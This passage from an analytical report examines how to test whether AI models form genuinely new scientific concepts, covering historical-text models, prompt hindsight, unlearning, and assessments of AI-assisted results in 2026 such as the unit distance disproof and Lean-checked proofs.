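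Reinforcement learning may be a better way to make up the difference. Nineteenth-century examinations contain many mathematics and mechanics problems with checkable answers, and a historical model could train on these without learning any later physics. If it still failed, that would be more interesting than the failure of a model trained only to continue old books.

### What talkie learned about programming

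In one test, Talkie's developers checked whether a historical model can learn something entirely absent from its training texts. They gave it examples of Python functions and asked it to write new ones. It had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one program was correct. Because the model should know nothing about digital computers, this is a cleaner test of few-shot learning than any that uses a modern model.

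Talkie did far worse than models trained on the web, though historical models improved slowly as they got larger. All of its correct programs were single simple lines or slight changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

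It may, but the allowance of 100 attempts leaves room for a duller explanation. A model that merely copied the line, and changed that sign by accident once in 100 attempts, would pass the problem with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An experimenter could rule this out by counting how often the model makes the same change when the new function has a neutral name. If the minus sign appears mainly when the prompt calls for decoding, the model has connected an instruction in English to an operation in an unfamiliar language. That would be good evidence that it learned a new rule from examples. The concepts would still be old, since people had long used such ciphers and arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition.

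### Hindsight in the prompt

Someone who writes a prompt for an Einstein test knows the answer and will find it hard not to hint at it. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against such a "guiding hand", but for special relativity they suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation was a consequence of Einstein's theory, and nobody measured it directly until 1938. Asking a model to explain why moving clocks run slow, even in the language of 1904, gives away a central part of the discovery.

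In the elevator example, a prompt can give away much of the answer. If the experimenter describes a sealed box, an acceleration and two falling objects, then asks what this implies about gravity, he has already carried out the first two steps of the optimist's loop. If he adds that the results are suspiciously alike, he has also done the third. The model then only has to infer a rule from a scene that someone chose because it leads to that rule.

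With an open model, an experimenter can put a rough number on this help. Suppose a model states the equivalence principle once in a million answers when asked a general question about gravity, but once in ten after the elevator prompt. The prompt has then supplied

$$\log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.000001} \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

of the 20 bits needed to find the statement among a million. He doesn't need a million runs to estimate the smaller figure, because he can calculate the probability the model gives to a particular wording, though other wordings of the same idea would raise the total. A success would still be worth something here. It would show that the idea was within reach once a person had pointed at the right place, and it would say little about whether the model could have found the place.

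Testers can reduce hindsight by using problems as people of the time described them. In a 1900 lecture, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. One concerned the Earth's motion through the ether, and the other concerned how energy is divided among the motions of molecules. These correspond well to the later development of relativity and quantum theory. Using Kelvin's own words avoids modern phrasing, but choosing Kelvin still relies on hindsight, since other physicists worried about problems that came to nothing. A fairer test would present a long list of problems from journals of the period, compiled by someone who doesn't know the target discovery.

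Another control is to write prompts that hint just as strongly at false theories. One prompt could hint that an unseen planet pulls on Mercury, and another that the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law differs slightly from 2. If the model adopts these ideas as readily as it adopts the equivalence principle, it is probably following the hints.

### Sampling and grading the answers

The experimenters should decide in advance how many answers the model will generate, and publish all of them. They should also require the model to choose its best answer before anyone reads them. Otherwise, a physicist who searches 10,000 answers for the one that resembles relativity would be supplying the judgement that a discoverer needs.

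Graders can be too generous because they know what was discovered later. If a model trained on texts from before 1900 writes that light consists of small particles, a grader may credit it with anticipating photons, even though Newton held such a theory and the model could have learned it from any history of optics. The new claim in Einstein's 1905 paper was that each portion of light has energy proportional to the light's frequency. Newton's *Principia* also already states that a force accelerating all bodies equally and in the same direction doesn't change how they move relative to one another. An answer about gravity and acceleration goes beyond Newton only if it extends this principle to light or to physics in general.

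Curved space is also an unreliable sign of a conceptual jump. The English mathematician William Clifford suggested in 1870 that the motion of matter might really be a change in the curvature of space. A historical model could repeat this without any leak of later texts and without forming a new idea. Graders should therefore list beforehand what the period's texts already contained and look for consequences that go beyond it, such as a prediction for the bending of starlight.

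For blind grading, the experimenters would mix the historical model's answers with answers from a modern model of equal size and passages by physicists of the period, all unlabeled. Differences in style may reveal the sources, so graders should judge a bare list of claims where possible. The modern model also helps check the task. If it cannot explain why light bends in an accelerating elevator, even though its training texts discuss this, then the prompt is unclear or models of that size cannot do the reasoning, and experimenters can conclude little from the historical model's failure. If the modern model succeeds and the historical model fails, the modern model may only have remembered the answer.

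### Removing one idea from a modern model

Historical models are weak because they have so little training text. An alternative is to make a strong modern model forget later knowledge. The simplest way is to use a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt stating that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A model prompted to reason as if in 1906 might avoid Einstein's name and still propose observing stars near the Sun during an eclipse.

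*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes changing a model's weights through "unlearning", which is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge, usually for privacy, copyright or safety. Yang would remove a known result together with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to the result. The model would then try to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. He suggests starting with a theorem, which a proof-checking program can verify, or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a word in a text. The paper reports no experiments.

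The forget-closure is hard to define so that the test is fair. If it is too small, the model can piece the result together from what remains. Taken literally, though, the closure would include everything the model needs to succeed, because the axioms entail T and every valid proof is a chain of reasoning that leads to T. Yang avoids this by exempting the permitted axioms and tools. The experimenter therefore decides which knowledge to forbid, and that decision largely determines how difficult the task is.

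For general relativity, the closure would be very large, covering black holes, the expanding universe, clock corrections in satellite navigation, and many biographies and films. Much modern writing on the geometry of curved spaces is also written with Einstein's theory in mind. Removing all this could damage the model's grasp of ordinary physics and mathematics. Yang would test for damage with unrelated questions, but a model could still answer questions about law and medicine after losing the mathematics that the derivation requires. Its failure to derive the theory would then not show a limit on discovery, although Yang treats failure as informative too.

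A success would be doubtful because the model might still retain the material it was supposed to forget. Yang cites evidence that models often recover such material after a little further training or a suitable prompt, and he includes tests for this. An experimenter could strengthen the tests by comparing the model with one that never read the material. The first model had not forgotten a theory if it relearns it from ten sentences while the second needs a thousand.

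Even a perfect version of Yang's pilot would mainly test deduction. The proof checker accepts a proof only if it follows from axioms the model was given, but the disputed step is choosing new axioms. The string-search algorithm comes a little closer to testing concept formation, because its inventors had to define a table that records where a word repeats its own beginning. But a programmer can define that table in existing terms, so by the grades used here it is a useful abbreviation, like momentum.

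A cleaner test would remove one modest idea from a modern web collection and train a large model from scratch on the rest. The weights would then hold no trace of the idea from earlier training, though an imperfect filter could still let it through. This would cost as much as training any other large model, and it would work much better for a concept with few connections to others than for relativity.

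The test that Wolf suggested, with a discovery too recent for the model to know, is cheaper and doesn't weaken the model by restricting its training data to older texts. The experimenter has to disconnect the model from the web and check when its training data end. Luo and colleagues note that the stated and effective dates can differ. Ideas also circulate in talks and preprints before the paper that makes them famous. A larger difficulty is that new frameworks are rare, and physicists needed years to see how much Einstein's or Planck's had changed physics. An experimenter who picks last year's discoveries will therefore mostly be testing recombination and new rules.

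## Judging discoveries that AI systems have made

During 2026, AI developers and scientists working with their models announced results on several famous problems in mathematics and physics. Nobody designed this work as a test of concept formation, so an assessor has to reconstruct afterwards what an experimenter would have controlled beforehand. She can do it in five steps:

1. Confirm that the result is correct, and that it answers the question people think it answers.
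2. Search for precedents, including in neighbouring fields.
3. Establish from prompts, logs and drafts who supplied the question and who supplied the turning idea, the step after which the rest was mostly labour.
4. Identify any concept that the field could not already define.
5. See whether others can use the idea on a different problem.

A computer can do much of the checking of a mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can verify every inference. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London,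 asks of such proofs. He checks that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians mean, that the code compiles, that it really ends in that theorem, and that no fault in the kernel let a bad step through. Software can help answer most of these questions, but only someone who understands the problem can judge whether the formal statement matches it.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance on the grid as his unit. Any point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². That makes about 8n pairs. At a distance of √1105, it has 32. The prime factors of 1105 are 5, 13 and 17, which all leave a remainder of 1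 when divided by 4, and multiplying by another prime of this kind doubles the number of points again.

The primes get larger, though, and the grid has to grow to make room for such long steps. Erdős's method gives about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where C is a constant, and the exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, from 1984, is of the order of n^{4/3}.

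On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model showed that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged with at least n^{1+δ} pairs at distance 1, but its proof gave no value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^{0.014} reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, so the improvement cannot be seen in any arrangement small enough to draw.

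The construction starts from Erdős's grid. A point with whole-number coordinates a and b corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and the choice between such factors produces the extra directions. Erdős used more and more primes within this system. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used a sequence of ever larger number systems, called number fields, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

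Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the proof so that a single prime, such as 101, is enough. In a number field of degree 2f (the degree measures the size of the system), 101 splits into f pairs of factors. The points form a lattice in a space made up of f planes, and the chosen steps have length one in every plane, so projecting the lattice onto one plane keeps those distances. Each pair of factors multiplies the number of possible steps by a fixed amount. Suppose that, after all losses, each point has on average u^f neighbours at unit distance, with u above 1, and that there are N = C^f points. Then

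$$u^f = N^{\log u / \log C}$$

and a fixed power of N is just what Erdős thought impossible. The difficulty is to stop the losses from growing faster than the gains. For this the proof needs an infinite sequence of number fields that stay well behaved as they get larger, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to obtain one in 1964.

### Precedents and logs

Nearly every part of the proof has a precedent. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used small primes that split, together with a similar counting argument, to find one special element of a number field. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from infinite towers of number fields. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna constructed towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, complains that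 the model's paper does not properly cite this closely related work.

Nobody had tried to make unit distances by fixing the primes and letting the degree of the number field grow. Sawin explains that this step is hard to see because the natural calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound for any other fixed number field, so there is no hint that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in families of number fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree but found it intimidating, because such constructions take a long time to work through and often fail. The model supplied the idea of letting the degree grow, which seems to have been the key step.

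Erdős posed the question and offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. OpenAI gave it to the model as part of a collection of his problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), researcher Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues verified the proof. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

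People did not direct the model to look for a counterexample, and most experts believed the conjecture. Yet Arul Shankar, who studied the model's written reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort looking for one. It quickly tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, wrote at one point that "Number fields deserve a closer look", and worked methodically once it had the crucial idea. OpenAI published only an abridged version of this reasoning, so outsiders cannot count the abandoned attempts. Its announcement also omits how many problems in the collection the model got wrong. Wood warns that readers who see only the success will misjudge what such models can do.

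### How specialists judged it

Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture and not proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He proposes to measure a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, roughly as

$$2^k + t$$

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. The power of two is there because an expert could do without a hint by trying all possible ones. "Look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, though a surprising one. Gowers suspects that the whole list for this proof is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem. If he is right, ten bits of hints amount to about a thousand directions, which a patient machine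 can try and a busy mathematician will not.

Thomas Bloom thinks people missed the construction because four unlikely things had to coincide: a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalising Erdős's grid to other number fields, and know the relevant theory. He says the result introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had had any reason to look for it. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas", and Tsimerman warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished.

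Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit experiment, regards the disproof as real conceptual progress, according to 张, who cites *Nature*. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute force. He also says that it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, and that this was unlike Einstein's kind of breakthrough.

By the grades used in this report, the theorem is a new rule in a given vocabulary, since Erdős could have stated it in 1946, and the proof is a recombination of known concepts. Mullainathan might grade the result higher, but he would have to point to an abstraction that number theorists could not already define, and every object in the simplified proof has a standard definition. Someone could also argue that the model replaced an assumption of the field, because nearly everyone had believed the conjecture. But mathematicians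 still want to answer the old question of how large the exponent can be. The answer is now known to lie between 1.014 and 4/3.

The idea seems useful elsewhere. By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two others had posted *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), on whether a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) followed in June and *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) in July. All three cite the disproof. This reuse by mathematicians suggests that the idea is valuable, but it is not evidence that the model could have applied it to another problem by itself.

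### Proofs that computers have checked and people do not yet understand

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down in finite time. The company released a paper and a Lean proof.

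A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in October that the proof in the paper does not match the Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI concedes that its models may have come up with two different proofs. The mismatch probably leaves the theorem intact but complicates the question of credit. Anyone looking for new concepts in the paper is studying an argument that Lean has not verified, and the verified one exists only as code.

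The key idea is also harder to trace than in the unit distance case. Mathematicians working on closely related results had used Codex for months, sometimes on unpublished drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that neither its researchers nor its agents looked at this private material. In its first account, however, the company could not rule out that de-identified data from such use had helped to improve its models. There is no evidence that the system was trained on the drafts, but outsiders cannot rule it out, so they cannot fully verify that the idea was original.

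The theorem that smooth flow can break down is a new rule stated in the vocabulary of the original problem. NewsNowGR quotes a similar view from *The Books' Journal*, that such systems find the needle after somebody else has built the haystack and told them where to look. The theorem now has support from outside OpenAI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits for publication and two years of general acceptance before it decides.

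In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them, while Torres cites Quanta Magazine as counting 377 and reporting that most came from a single prompt. Anyone can check the results that have a Lean proof, subject to Buzzard's question about the statement, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. As far as the public record shows, nobody has counted how many of them specialists have confirmed. Grading them as a batch would therefore make little sense. The use of a single prompt only shows that a person gave little help after choosing the question.

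The dispute over a later claim was entirely about whether the formal statement matched the problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe all the known forces except gravity, and one of the Clay Institute's problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. On 10 November five physicists whom the company had asked to assess the proof said they were satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

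Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. So the theorem can be correct, as checked in Lean, while the announcement is misleading about its importance. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a very important milestone. But he traces it to methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On his account, the proof mainly recombines existing methods at enormous length.

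The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function is zero, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files independently, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and had a second kernel check the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them. An assessor could hardly ask for stronger evidence that the proof is correct.

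She can say much less about concepts. With the help of several AI models, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide that reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Terence Tao had said in March that the problem was prized because it seemed to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Those would get different grades here. Specialists will need time to find out which one the code contains, and until they do, the result counts as at least a new rule.

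Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. In IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he describes months of work with Claude, credits it with one choice, the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics. A log of those months would help an assessor more than another check of the code.

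### Physicists working with a model

In early 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger and three colleagues were stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger picked a problem that was hard but clear enough to pose to a machine. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the calculation by hand. The answer to the physicists' question is a new rule about quantities that physicists already calculate.

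Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, was unusually explicit about what he and GPT-6 Astra each contributed. He wanted to put particles such as electrons and quarks on a lattice, a grid of points that makes the theory mathematically well defined, without breaking a symmetry of the weak nuclear force. Craig chose to extend a method that Martin Lüscher worked out for a simpler case in 1998. According to the statement Woit quotes in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, GPT-6 Astra produced most of the proof after several rounds of revision with Craig and outside experts. The strategy therefore came from Lüscher and Craig, and the result extends a known method.

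Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and gave Stanford as his affiliation, made a far bigger claim on 25 November in a preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. He developed the theory over several months with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The preprint considers a causal diamond, which is the region enclosed by light spreading from one event and light converging on a later one. Chandrasekaran first solves the equations of general relativity on the boundary of this region, then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones.

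He claims four main results. A calculation in which a pair of gravitons, the quanta of gravity, appears and disappears gives a finite answer. A diamond has a finite number of quantum states. The entropy of a black hole is a quarter of its area in natural units, the formula Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s. Finally, he recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The finite answer for the graviton pair need not conflict with the infinities of the usual method, which expands everything in powers of the gravitational constant G. An expression such as G log G is finite for every small positive G but has no such expansion, so someone who tries to calculate its terms one by one will get an infinity.

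The main weakness is that the theory may not exist. iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports a critic's objection that the preprint assumes as an axiom a basic symmetry of general relativity, that the laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The preprint does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms, and if none does, its finite answers describe nothing. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* reports three limitations stated in the preprint: it leaves out matter, relies on a heuristic step for the existence of states in the diamond, and predicts nothing that anyone can now measure.

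Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the work does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review the preprint, and it listed more than ten faults. Woit dismissed the paper as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI, and said that none of the thousands of similar claims he had looked through had held up. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, found that it had no testable hypothesis and overlapped heavily with published ideas. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects these reactions, along with a milder one from Nirmalya Kajuri, who was impressed that work that would once have taken years was done in a few months.

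Oppenheim defends a rival theory. The track record of similar papers, which Woit cites, is a reason for low expectations but does not identify an error. The objection about consistency is stronger because Chandrasekaran could answer it only with mathematics. Recovering the entropy formula helps his case less than it may seem, because string theory and loop quantum gravity also reproduce it, at least in some cases. Anyone building a theory of quantum gravity also knows in advance that the theory must produce this formula.

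If the theory were right, it might replace an assumption of physics. It has not yet passed the first step, so it gets no grade. Even if it succeeded, it would be unclear who deserved the credit. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran, speaking in October about another project, said the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the AI agents develop calculations and try alternatives. If he worked the same way on this theory, the part that would count as a new framework came from him.

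### Whether AI is moving away from theory

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think that the most visible AI contributions to physics have reversed the order in which the subject developed. People first predicted astronomical events from cycles, as Mayan astronomers did, then found formulas such as Kepler's, and later built theories on principles. AI began with programs like BACON that output formulas. Its most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins and GraphCast for the weather, predict very accurately but output no laws. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what developers choose to optimise. They argue that a predictor without explicit assumptions cannot go through a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because its developers simply retrain it when it fails.

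They sort discoveries into three categories: new solutions and capabilities (A), new equations or laws (B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (C). They find no AI discoveries in category C. They explain that "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", and that the scarce skill is judging which new idea will be worth the effort. Leading physicists have an intuition for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from.

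The claim about category C agrees with the grades given here. The trend is less convincing because it depends on which systems count as visible, and the developers of AlphaFold and GraphCast set out to predict, not to explain. AI-Newton, the gluon formula and the proofs of 2026 are all explicit, and Shalyt and colleagues put formulas that language models produced for particle collisions in category B. That category is also very wide. It includes both Kepler's laws and the Higgs mechanism, so a system that came up with the Higgs mechanism would get the same grade as one that fitted an ellipse to a planet's orbit.

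They also think that training pushes language models towards the consensus of a field, whereas a revolutionary idea looks wrong from within that field. The unit distance proof counts somewhat against this view, because the model spent most of its effort working against the consensus. However, it did so within a single run, on a question that a proof could settle. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years without any such check. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that adopts temporary axioms, derives their consequences and revises the axioms when it meets a contradiction or a conflict with data. Chandrasekaran's preprint gives axioms and some of their consequences but does not test them.

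### What produced the results

| Result | Source of the question | Source of the turning idea, on public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős | The model | New rule, by recombination |
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians | Unclear | New rule |
| Yang–Mills existence | Mathematicians and physicists | Largely Balaban | New rule at most, by recombination |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude, shares unclear | At least a new rule |
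| Gluon formula | Strominger and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | New rule |
| Particles on a lattice | Craig | Lüscher and Craig | New rule, by extending a known method |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | Probably Chandrasekaran | None until someone shows it is consistent |

No public evidence shows that few-shot inference or internal simulation produced any of these results. The best evidence is for the unit distance problem, where the model's reasoning looks like a search through many constructions, guided by some sense of which were promising. Nobody reports giving it worked examples to infer a rule from. It may have made its own by trying small cases, but this does not appear in the accounts of its reasoning. Gowers also points out that much thinking may lie behind each written step. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined the network's internal activity as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT.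 By contrast, researchers could link AlphaZero's new chess concepts to play inside an exact simulator.

The gluon formula is the most likely example of few-shot inference. If GPT-5.2 Pro saw a few cases that the physicists had worked out by hand and guessed the general formula from them, it did what the optimist describes, within the existing vocabulary. Reading the prompts would settle whether this happened. In the work on the Riemann Hypothesis and quantum gravity, whatever the models contributed is hard to separate from months of human guidance.

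The effect of reinforcement learning is even harder to assess, because it lies in the model's weights and doesn't appear in a log. A developer could compare the same model before and after that stage of training. OpenAI has already measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, and it could repeat this while giving the models Gowers's hints one at a time. If "look for a counterexample" hardly changed the success rate but "let the degree grow" raised it from 1% to 50%, the second hint would contain the idea that the model rarely produces on its own, and the developer would know which part of its reasoning to study.
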